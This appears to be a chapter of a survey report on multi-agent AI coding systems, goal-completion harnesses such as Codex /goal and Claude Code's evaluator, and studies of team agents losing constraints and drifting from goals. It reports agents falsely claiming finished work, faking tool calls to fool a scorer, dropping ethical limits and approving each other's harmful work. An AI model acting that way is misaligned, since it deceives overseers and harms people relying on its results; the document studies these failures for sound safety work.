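Cursor tested the new system against its predecessor by having both rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet or SQLite's source code, and they were not told about the test suite that would grade their work. Cursor used four combinations of models, and the table shows the results Lin reports for some of them.

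| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting edits, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under 2 hours | under 1,000 in 4 hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Crates (packages of code), Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planning for Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |
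| Tests passed at the 4-hour limit, all combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |

The 54 crates included three separate packages for SQL, the language for querying databases, so planners had done the same job three times. Cursor stopped the old Grok 4.5 run in less than two hours. By then it had made 68,000 commits, at about 70 times the new system's pace, and much of that activity was agents interfering with each other. Every combination eventually passed all the tests under the new system. The old system also passed them all with Fable 5 as the planner, but it needed more than six times as much code.

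These are Cursor's results for its own product. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* notes that SpaceX had recently bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. Cursor also left out its first choice of model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the prompts.

A larger difficulty is that Cursor changed many other things along with the design documents. It wrote a new version control system, the software that combines everyone's edits. It also added a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, a way to split files that had grown too large, a guide that agents write for their successors, and several kinds of reviewer. Lin suspects that the reviewers helped a great deal, because some saw a worker's whole history and others saw only the finished code, so they missed different things. That would fit Banu's model,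 in which checkers are most useful when their mistakes are independent of the workers'. Without runs that add one change at a time, nobody can tell how much the shared documents helped by themselves.

The experiment also doesn't show that many agents write a better database than one. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, but graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusion about their quality. Cursor did compare costs, and according to The Decoder, Opus 4.8 cost $5,153 alone and $1,339 when it planned for the cheaper Composer 2.5.

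### Why the findings seem to disagree

Cursor's equal agents failed using a shared file, but DeLM's equal agents, using a shared log, did better than systems with a planner. A planner nearly doubled the success rate on finance questions but halved it in Minecraft. These results are easier to reconcile if the comparison covers more than whether a system has a planner or equal agents.

Which design does better depends largely on whether the task has parts that agents can finish separately. The finance questions and the database with an 835-page manual have such parts, but crafting a wall and talking with one customer do not. This can change during a job, as it did when Carlini's compiler project moved from hundreds of independent tests to compiling the Linux kernel. The pharmacy has both kinds of work. Several agents can easily split up the job of checking the allergy warning on 5,000 product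 pages, but a single agent may be quicker at finding out why one page takes 4 seconds to load, because it can follow the delay from step to step.

Stronger models leave less for a team to add, as the atlas task shows. This is the plausible idea behind the 45% ceiling, even if the exact figure isn't reliable. But stronger models may also work together better. Cursor's early agents could not manage a lock on a file, while the much newer models in DeLM coordinated with little trouble. DeLM's teams were small, however, and had more help from the harness, so it is hard to tell how much the models contributed.

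It also matters which agents have the stronger model. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, weak planners with strong workers did better than strong planners with weak workers. Cursor found that an expensive planner with cheap workers gave similar quality to using a strong model throughout. The tasks may explain the difference. In web research, a worker has to recognise the crucial fact, and a planner can't make up for a worker that misses it. In Cursor's SQLite project, the planner could settle the difficult questions first and give workers detailed instructions. The worker model, Composer 2.5, was also good at programming, unlike some of the weak workers in the earlier study.

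The term "shared record" covers very different mechanisms. Cursor's agents all had to change one file and operate its lock themselves. In DeLM, software settles competing claims, and Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task. The failure of Cursor's file is evidence against making agents queue for a single document, but much weaker evidence against sharing information in general.

Which design does better also depends on whether the agents work at the same time. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared a system that warns agents about conflicting edits with one that schedules their work to avoid conflicts. When agents worked at the same time in nine scripted scenarios, warnings reduced conflicts only from 13 to 12, because the agents had already made their edits when the warnings arrived. Scheduling reduced conflicts to zero. When agents worked one after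 another, the warnings came early enough and did as well as scheduling. The scenarios were artificial, and a real planner can struggle to coordinate a larger team. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager with eight engineers began to assign several of them different functions in the same file, which risked the conflicts it was supposed to prevent.

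The last difference is whether anyone is responsible for the whole result. No agent was responsible for it in Cursor's first design, and the hard problems stayed unsolved. A root planner can take that responsibility, as can each agent in DeLM, and Carlini's test suite served a similar purpose by checking his compiler as a whole. Making planners responsible for every part is not enough, because in Cursor's recursive design three planners could each deliver a working SQL package for a database that needed only one.

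## Who decides that the goal has been reached?

None of Cursor's three planners with a working SQL package could tell whether the whole database was finished. Agents also misjudge their own part of the work, and one such mistake can end the whole team's job. *SHIELDA* (2025), which classifies how agents fail, describes a multi-agent system that produced a design and then stopped because it assumed the task was complete. The agents that should have built and checked the design never started.

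### How often agents wrongly report success

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked programming agents to review collections of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. The files fitted into every model's context window, and a file counted as covered if the agent had read a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files.

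Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file.

When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate to subagents, more runs covered every file, but the agents were no more honest about incomplete reviews. They failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of incomplete runs, depending on the model. Anthropic has acknowledged that one of these models, Opus 5, can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The study used large collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in everyday work.

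An agent can also do everything it reports and still be wrong about the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer service agents told simulated customers with what was in the database. An agent might, for example, announce a refund that was not in the database. Such false claims made up 45% to 48% of failures on airline and retail tasks, but only 3% on telephone and internet support, where the simulated customer could check the result. This fits the idea that a second party with access to the facts discourages false claims, but the study had only one set of tasks where the customer could check, with 15 false claims. Most conversations succeeded, so false claims occurred in about 6% overall.

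An agent that falsely reports success has often made no progress at all. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models as embodied agents, which move around and handle objects, and found that this was true of between 65% and 88% of their false reports of success.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame, because a grader that cannot tell finished work from a convincing report will reward both, and the report takes less work to produce. They did not test this. Context limits were another cause. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared the limit of its context window, and that this behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5.

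### Codex's goal mode

Two products of 2026 keep the goal outside the conversation, where compaction cannot alter it. One is OpenAI's Codex, which gained a goal command in April. Once given a goal, Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*).

patleeman (2026), in *Codex /goal Implementation*, describes how this works. Codex stores one goal for each thread, its name for a session, in a small database. The entry contains the objective, a status, an optional token budget, and running totals of the tokens and time spent. An agent's turn normally ends when it replies to the user. If the goal is still active at that point, the harness can start another turn and put the objective back into the model's context.

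*OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, an analysis of the program's source code, lists six possible statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Work continues | The user, by setting or resuming the goal |
| Paused | Work has stopped for now | The user or the harness |
| Blocked | The agent cannot go on without help | The agent |
| Usage-limited | The account has reached a usage limit | The harness |
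| Budget-limited | The goal's token budget has run out | The harness |
| Complete | The goal has been reached | The agent |

The agent that does the work therefore also decides when it is complete. Codex instructs the agent to assume that completion is unproven, derive concrete requirements from the objective and check them against the current state of the project. The agent must not redefine success as something smaller or easier, or treat a failure to find remaining work as proof of completion. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that passing tests are not enough if they don't cover every requirement in the objective. The agent may report that it is blocked only after the same obstacle has stopped it for three turns in a row.

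Running out of budget does not count as reaching the goal. *Codex Source Dive (II)* gives the example of a goal to cut a shop's checkout time from 180 milliseconds to below 120. If the budget runs out when the checkout time is 130 milliseconds, the harness marks the goal as budget-limited and prompts the agent to summarise its progress and what remains.

Codex also has a procedure for changing the goal, which DeLM's instructions lacked. When a user edits the objective, the harness tells the agent that the new version replaces the old one and that it should avoid work that served only the old version.

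All this protects the objective well, but the agent still judges whether its own work is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition, and that they don't need to monitor it. That confidence may not show that the goal has been reached, since many of the agents in Smyth and colleagues' study presumably sounded confident too.

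### Claude Code's separate evaluator

Claude Code also has a goal command, but it gives the completion test to a different model. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, the harness sends the user's condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one called Haiku. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

- "Not yet met": Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
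- "Met": the harness clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible": the harness clears the goal and records it as failed.

Claude cannot close the goal just by announcing that it has finished. But a single "impossible" verdict from a small model ends the attempt, while Codex waits for three blocked turns. Claude Code also handles limits less cleanly than Codex, because users can set one by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. A run that reaches its twentieth turn without finishing the work then satisfies the condition, and the record could show the goal as achieved.

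The evaluator does not run commands or open files. If Claude runs the tests, the evaluator can read the output in the conversation. But if Claude only writes that every product page still shows the allergy warning, the evaluator has no evidence beyond that statement. Anthropic therefore advises users to specify how Claude should prove the result, and to include in the condition anything that must not change while Claude works.

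Advani's study suggests that judging success from a transcript is difficult. Five models read customer service conversations and judged whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. When each method could flag a tenth of the conversations for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims of success and the best model caught 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a well-written condition in Claude Code should be easier to judge than a whole conversation.

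An agent can also falsify the transcript itself. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that tried to cheat on a hacking test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

If a subagent is still running when Claude's turn ends, Claude Code skips the evaluation because the work could still change. When the subagent finishes, its result starts a new turn, and the evaluator gives a verdict at the end of the first turn that leaves nothing running. Once the goal has waited 30 minutes, a check-in is due, in which the harness lists the running tasks and prompts Claude to fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, and further ones come every two hours. An unattended session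 gets at most three check-ins before the user has to return.

This prevents Claude Code from declaring the goal reached while a subagent is halfway through an edit, but it doesn't show the evaluator any more of what the subagent did. The conversation normally contains the subagent's result but not the history behind it, so both Claude and the evaluator are likely to miss anything the subagent leaves out of its report.

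Neither command guarantees a better solution. In *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem*, Azam tried both on one difficult network-design problem in July 2026 and concluded that they were not a game changer. The extra turns sometimes led to a better solution and sometimes went into developing a bad idea.

### Feature lists, running the product and hidden tests

A harness can run the checks itself instead of asking a model whether they passed. *The agent said it ran the checks* (Sarajčić, 2026) recommends a stop hook, a program that runs automatically when an agent tries to finish. If the checks fail, the agent receives the results and has to continue. This prevents the agent from finishing just by claiming that it ran the tests, but Sarajčić points out that it does not show that the tests cover the right things.

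The response to a failed check matters too. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a harness rule that ended a session if the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, usually before the work was done, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. Asking the agent for the missing marker would have been less wasteful.

Another option is to write down every part of the finished product before the work begins. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, published by Justin Young of Anthropic in November 2025, reports that agents that joined a project late saw how much already existed and wrongly declared it finished. In Young's design, the first agent expands the user's request into a list of features, with steps for testing each one. ZenML, which maintains a database of such projects, reports that the list for a copy of Anthropic's chat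 website had over 200 features, all initially marked as not passing. Later agents build one feature at a time and may change only its pass mark in the list.

The list records progress and also defines completion, since the project is finished when every feature passes. Young stored it in JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to alter or delete entries in JSON than in ordinary text. That implies they still could, so a harness with permissions like PatchBoard's would be safer. The workers also decided when to tick each item, and they often ticked features they had not tested from start to finish.

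A separate evaluator can test those features by using the product. In an experiment with Opus 4.5, Anthropic had a builder and an evaluator agree on what "done" meant before each stage of a program for making video games. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program and scored it, and the stage failed if any score fell below a threshold. This process produced a playable game, whereas a single agent had produced one whose characters did not respond to the controls.

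The team's version cost over 20 times as much and also had a planner, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the evaluator. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment, because early versions found real faults and then approved the work anyway. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the builder could already do reliably alone.

A builder that knows the criteria can aim at them and neglect everything else. Hidden tests, like the ones Cursor used for SQLite, reduce this risk, but they cannot guide the work as the visible tests did for Carlini's compiler, so a long project may need both. In *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, Kenny (2026) has people set the goal and protect the measure of success, while a separate scorer examines what the product does. Kenny warns that tests catch only the failures people already know to look for. For example, a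 screen can look complete while storing no data.

### How the allergy warning disappears

Suppose the pharmacy's only completion test is the script that compares the average load time with the 2-second target. The script visits the site without logging in, so the site has no allergies on file for that visit and should never show a warning.

Compressing the images and loading the reviews last bring the average down to 2.6 seconds. Much of the remaining delay comes from the allergy lookup, which the page runs for every visitor. One worker moves the lookup to the end, so the warning appears after the rest of the page is ready. The average falls to 1.8 seconds and the script passes. But the warning now arrives almost a second late, and a quick customer may already have pressed the buy button.

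A second worker then stores finished pages and serves the same copy to everyone. The copies come from visits without a login, so they contain neither a warning nor the code for the lookup. The average drops to 0.9 seconds, and the script passes by a wider margin than before. Neither worker meant to remove the warning, and both can truthfully report that they made the pages faster and that the test passed.

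A stop hook would run the same script and let them finish. If its condition mentioned only the load time, Claude Code's evaluator would correctly return "met". Codex would have the same problem with a goal like making a home page usable in less than 1 second, which OpenAI's *Prompting* offers as a model. Codex takes both its instructions and its completion criteria from the text of the goal, so a constraint missing from that text is missing from both.

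The pharmacy therefore needs to include the warning in the goal and test for it separately. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, recommends property tests, which define what must never happen and generate thousands of cases to try to cause it. Here, a customer must never be able to buy a medicine that conflicts with the allergies on their file without first seeing the warning. The test would log in as invented customers with different allergies and try to buy medicines they should avoid, and both workers' changes would fail it.

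Osmani also suggests running the old and new versions of a system on the same random inputs and comparing the results. This could reveal a requirement that nobody had written down, for example that the old site also warned about medicines related to the one on the customer's file.

A person at the pharmacy should still decide which differences matter. Reading every change is unrealistic when agents produce most of the code. Osmani reports in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of that team's code. He argues in *Agentic Verification* that a human is still responsible for what is released but now reviews evidence as well as code changes. A pharmacist could approve the list of forbidden outcomes before the work starts, then examine the cases where the old and new sites differ and place a few test orders before the new pages go live.

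## What is lost when a goal is divided among agents?

The two workers who made the allergy warning disappear were each doing a sensible job on a small part of the site. A single agent in charge of the whole site might have made the same changes, so the story doesn't show that dividing the work caused the harm. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing single agents with teams using the same model on the same tasks. The teams more often sacrificed the ethical part of the goal.

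### A consultancy and a software team

The consultancy answered requests from imaginary clients. Shen and colleagues based its ten scenarios on US federal enforcement actions, so each one included a profitable course of action that had got someone into trouble. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web search intern exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent received a list of roles and simulated the discussion itself before writing its proposal.

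In the software team, a project manager agent divided each task into tickets, and coders needed a colleague's approval for their work. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles with at least 5 million views in total and less than 5% misinformation. The other was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a budget too small to treat everyone. Each task had two targets that no program could meet together.

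Shen and colleagues had seven language models from different companies grade each solution to these 12 tasks on business and ethics, and put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The models graded business with a rubric from consulting competitions and ethics with the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers did not need judges for the software, because they could run each program on new data and count the views, costs, misinformation and missed sepsis cases.

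*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, reports that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics, on average, than single agents. The difference was very large when a bank asked how to make its consumer lending more profitable and mentioned that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue. The single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team averaged 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target these customers and proposed financial education instead. The team proposed finding borrowers in areas where household incomes were below $45,000 and sending them automatic refinancing offers.

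The two scores partly oppose each other by design. A proposal loses points on the business rubric for switching to a more ethical problem than the client's, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics. Shen and colleagues therefore removed every refusal and compared the remaining proposals. On the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, the single agents' lead in ethics fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so more than three quarters of it remained.

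Human annotators also scored single agents higher than teams. They rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from a team, and they judged what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, while the language models' ratings averaged 0.85 and 0.42. The annotators were crowdworkers, and only one rated each proposal, so their ratings are better evidence that single agents score higher than of how large the gap is.

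### From a 5% limit to 88%

The transcripts show how a team can lose a constraint that nobody decided to drop. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that set the misinformation target at below 20%, although the task set it at 5%. Another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. In the end, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, and they drew 4.1 million views. In a single agent's run, the documentation kept the 5% limit and the code ranked suspicious articles lower. That program still recommended 20% misinformation and drew 2.7 million views.

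Shen and colleagues explain that neither coding agent on the team had the other's work in view. The two shared one codebase, so either could have opened the other's file, but their tickets gave them no reason to.

In the consultancy, too, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their part without considering those concerns. Herbert Simon described something similar in human organisations, where people come to treat their own department's subgoal as the aim. Across the 50 news runs with each design, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, whereas teams mostly used a language model alone.

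### Three handoffs at 95%

The news team had only one level of delegation. In larger systems such as Cursor's, planners create further planners, so a constraint may pass through several handoffs before it reaches a worker. Suppose each handoff keeps a given constraint with probability p. After k handoffs, the worker still has it with probability

pᵏ

If each handoff has a 95% chance of passing on a constraint, a worker three handoffs down receives it about 86% of the time (0.95³). If the harness puts the original goal statement into every worker's context, workers at any depth receive the constraint 100% of the time.

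The odds are worse for a whole team. Suppose the pharmacy's root planner briefs a planner for the website, which briefs a planner for the product pages, which writes separate briefs for ten workers. One uninformed worker is enough to break the allergy warning, so the constraint must be passed on in all twelve handoffs. At 95% per handoff, the chance of that is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

This calculation assumes that all handoffs are equally reliable, that one loss doesn't make another more likely, that a lost constraint never comes back, and that a constraint is either fully present or gone. Real teams can do better, because workers can ask questions and planners can check results. Planners may also drop the same kinds of constraint every time. If they always dropped the same 5% of constraints, a worker at any depth would have the other 95%. But every worker would lack the same ones, probably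 those that look irrelevant to a narrow task.

A worker can receive a constraint and still not follow it. A worker given the whole goal statement has more to read and may overlook something that a short brief would have made obvious. Suppose each handoff preserves a constraint 95% of the time, and workers follow it 98% of the time when it appears in a brief and 90% of the time when it appears in a long document. After one handoff, the brief does better, at 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. After three handoffs, it falls to 84% and the document does better. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the original text becomes more valuable as the number of handoffs grows. A harness can also give workers both the brief and the original text.

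### Constraints that survive only as remarks

Measured losses vary far more than a fixed 95% would suggest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, 2026) created office tasks in which a reviewer correctly found a reason to stop, and a handoff then passed the case to another agent that had to act. In one example, the task was to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but security had not approved it. The handoff described the approval as a formality. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

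When the handoff passed on the reviewer's original finding, every constraint stayed intact. Light summarising weakened 25% of them but never led the next agent to take a forbidden action. The researchers' "normal" handoff weakened all of them, and the next agent took a forbidden action in 54.2% of cases. Under the assumptions above, losing 25% at each of three handoffs would leave 42% of constraints intact.

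When Sun and colleagues restored the full finding to 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only a label that marked the finding as a reason to stop also prevented every forbidden action, but adding only the unmet requirement left the rate at 73.4%. Knowing that the approval was compulsory apparently mattered more than knowing that it was missing. AOrchestra's main agent made a similar mistake with Django when it knew about the unsafe search filters but treated them as an acceptable trade-off.

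Sun and colleagues chose styles of handoff that were likely to weaken constraints, and they instructed the acting agent that it could proceed if there was only a caveat, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday work. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies that found losses without anyone trying to cause them. On tasks involving financial rules, using a model with 32 billion parameters, a single agent lost no policy facts, while a planner with subagents weakened or lost 85% of them. Handoff summaries also tended to keep facts but drop the limits on their use, and a fixed format did not reliably help. But in a study called MasDrift, reminding the model of the original request at every call reduced unauthorised actions.

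### Objections that nobody acts on

A constraint can reach several agents and still have no effect on the result. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, some agents objected by email to unethical ideas. Other agents who were busy with their own tasks ignored the objections and then left the objectors out of later emails.

Other objections changed only the wording of a team's proposal, though single agents with the same doubts changed the plan. The team that wanted to target poorer borrowers added a "compliance documentation framework" to help the bank defend itself to regulators. Shen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful contributes to this, because it makes an agent more likely to add a caveat to another agent's idea than to reject it.

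In the software team, reviewers deferred to the agents they were reviewing. They generally ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed. During one news run, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method, but it approved the script without mentioning the conflict.

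Agents can also abandon correct objections in work that raises no ethical questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a forecasting case in which a minority of agents had the right view but gave it up when the agents criticised one another's answers.

### When every agent leaves safety to another

Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models that merely expected to work in a group, without exchanging any messages. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved that if members of a group decide one after another and each has a meaningful influence, in some cases more than one of them will be to blame for the outcome.

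Srinivasan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the consultancy study, looked for this behaviour in teams of one project manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, the teams had to write a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, catching 95% of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

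Averaged over five Claude models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams' programs. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it miss cases, and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviours statistically account for 84% of it.

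This suggests but doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the difference, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's final result beforehand, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, and that could have been due to chance.

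Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of adding reviewers, and none closed the gap on the sepsis task: each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the project manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and send back any work that harmed it did not close the gap either. Review was also unreliable on the news task, with or without these instructions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers miss cheating much more often when nobody tells them to look for it, but in these experiments even explicit instructions were not enough. This may be because each review began with one coder's piece of work, while the harm came from the finished program.

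Other changes worked better. For the three models with the largest gaps, the table shows how much higher each arrangement's detection rate for sepsis was than the ordinary team's, in percentage points.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 |
| Team with a group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 |
| Team with a safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 |
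| Team with a safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work, and every coder received it. The document did not lead to more testing of the finished program, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it worked by making the coders more cautious. In the consultancy, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise the ethics score of a team of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's.

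A team cannot catch more than 100% of cases, so the 84.2-point gain means the ordinary Mythos Preview team caught at most about 16% on average. By the same reasoning, the single agent caught at most about 75%, well short of the 95% target, so it is a useful comparison but not an example of safe performance. The improvement also had a downside, since catching more cases usually meant treating more patients. When two targets are incompatible, a safety lead can change which one the team misses, but it cannot make the team meet both.

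When a project has a safety lead, each coder is responsible for one part of the program, and the lead is responsible for one constraint across all the parts. On the pharmacy project, one agent would be responsible for the allergy warning and could undo any change to the images, page storage or database that broke the warning. Telling every worker to take care of the warning would not solve the original problem, because each could still assume that another had tested the finished site.

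### How general the gap is

The gap nearly disappeared on some of the original tasks when Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, both scored from 0 to 1.

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
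| Consultancy, ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis, business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Sepsis, ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News, business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| News, ethics | −0.142 | −0.142 |

Opus 4.5's better training raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount on the news task, so teams still scored as far below single agents as before.

Newer models did not consistently have smaller gaps. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap of the five on sepsis, at about 59 percentage points, and the smallest on news, at 3. The two weakest models on sepsis, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, had gaps of only about 1 and 5 points there, but between 12 and 17 on news. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task. The Cooperative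 AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise says that a group may lack a safety property, such as people's ability to monitor and correct it, even if every member has that property.

OpenAI's models showed no general gap. With GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both had low ethics scores. With GPT-5-Mini, teams often did worse on business because the agents failed to send emails or format them correctly. Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT proposals by OpenAI's own published rules, in case Claude's principles were the wrong standard. They found a difference in only some scenarios, including one of 1.4 points on the 7-point scale for the bank. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely its models' training follows those rules. Both studies used only a few models, mostly Anthropic's, so they show that a gap can occur but not how common it is.

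The structure of the organisation had little effect on business or ethics scores. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies at random, each with 3 to 16 agents, and varied their hierarchy, their roles and who could email whom. Strict hierarchies and designs with one central agent scored slightly lower on both measures, but the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a much larger effect. In the software tasks, even teams of two Opus 4.1 agents had lower ethics scores than a single agent, as did teams of four and eight.

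Structure hardly mattered, but a safety lead made a large difference. The 90 consultancies differed mainly in who did which job and who could talk to whom, while the safety lead changed who had authority over a constraint. This suggests that a designer should worry less about perfecting the hierarchy and more about who can stop the work when a constraint is at risk.

### Coordination failures in ordinary work

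Shen and colleagues set profit against ethics, but teams of agents also lose parts of a goal when there is no such conflict. Cemri and colleagues published the best-known catalogue of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. The first version covered five systems and 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later version based on 1,642 records of runs from seven systems.

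MAST sorts failures into 14 types in three categories: flawed system design, poor coordination between agents (which it calls inter-agent misalignment), and inadequate checking of the result. *ToMAS* (2026), which builds a test from these failures, explains that in inter-agent misalignment, agents don't correctly track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. This category accounts for 32.3% of failures in a breakdown that appears in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). The table combines the breakdown's figures with definitions that largely follow *LumiMAS* (2025). The first row's share is the remainder after subtracting the other five.

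| Type of coordination failure | What the agent does | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | Acts in a way that doesn't fit its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task derailment | Moves away from the intended goal | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | Goes ahead although something is unclear | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | Restarts the conversation and loses context | 2.2% |
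| Ignored input | Disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| Withheld information | Doesn't share something important | 0.8% |

Ignoring colleagues and withholding information together make up less than 3% of failures. This low figure may be compatible with the ignored emails in the consultancy, because the consultancy's teams did produce the proposals their clients wanted, and a count of failed tasks could easily miss a well-written proposal that is unethical. The coordination category may also miss constraints that a planner left out of its instructions, since a worker can't ignore or withhold something it never received. Some of these losses might be counted instead as disobeying the task specification, which accounts for another 11.8% of failures.

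Cemri and colleagues tried clearer role descriptions and better orchestration, and found that these were not enough by themselves. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models won't be enough either, because even an organisation of very capable people can fail badly if its structure is flawed.

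## How do goals drift over a long run, and can one agent pass drift to another?

A constraint can also weaken inside a single agent that received it intact. Suppose an agent is working on the pharmacy's site. On Monday it treats the allergy warning as fixed, on Tuesday it weighs the warning against speed, and by Wednesday it lists the warning as one of the remaining causes of delay. This is goal drift, because nobody with the authority to change the objective has changed it.

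If the manager relaxes the target to 2.5 seconds and the agent stops there, that is a legitimate revision. If the agent still treats the warning as required but breaks it through a programming mistake, that is an error, and the agent should fix it once someone points it out. An agent that has drifted may instead defend the change. All three can look the same from the outside, because in each case the site no longer matches the original goal statement.

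*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes goal drift from a gradual loss of accuracy. It describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model went off course in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the context window was, so a larger window would not necessarily prevent them.

### Measuring drift in a simulated fund

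To measure drift, researchers need a stated goal, a pressure towards a different one, and actions they can count. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a fictional investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions, called the system prompt, were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every quarter the agent received a budget and a list of stocks, each of which suited only one of the two goals.

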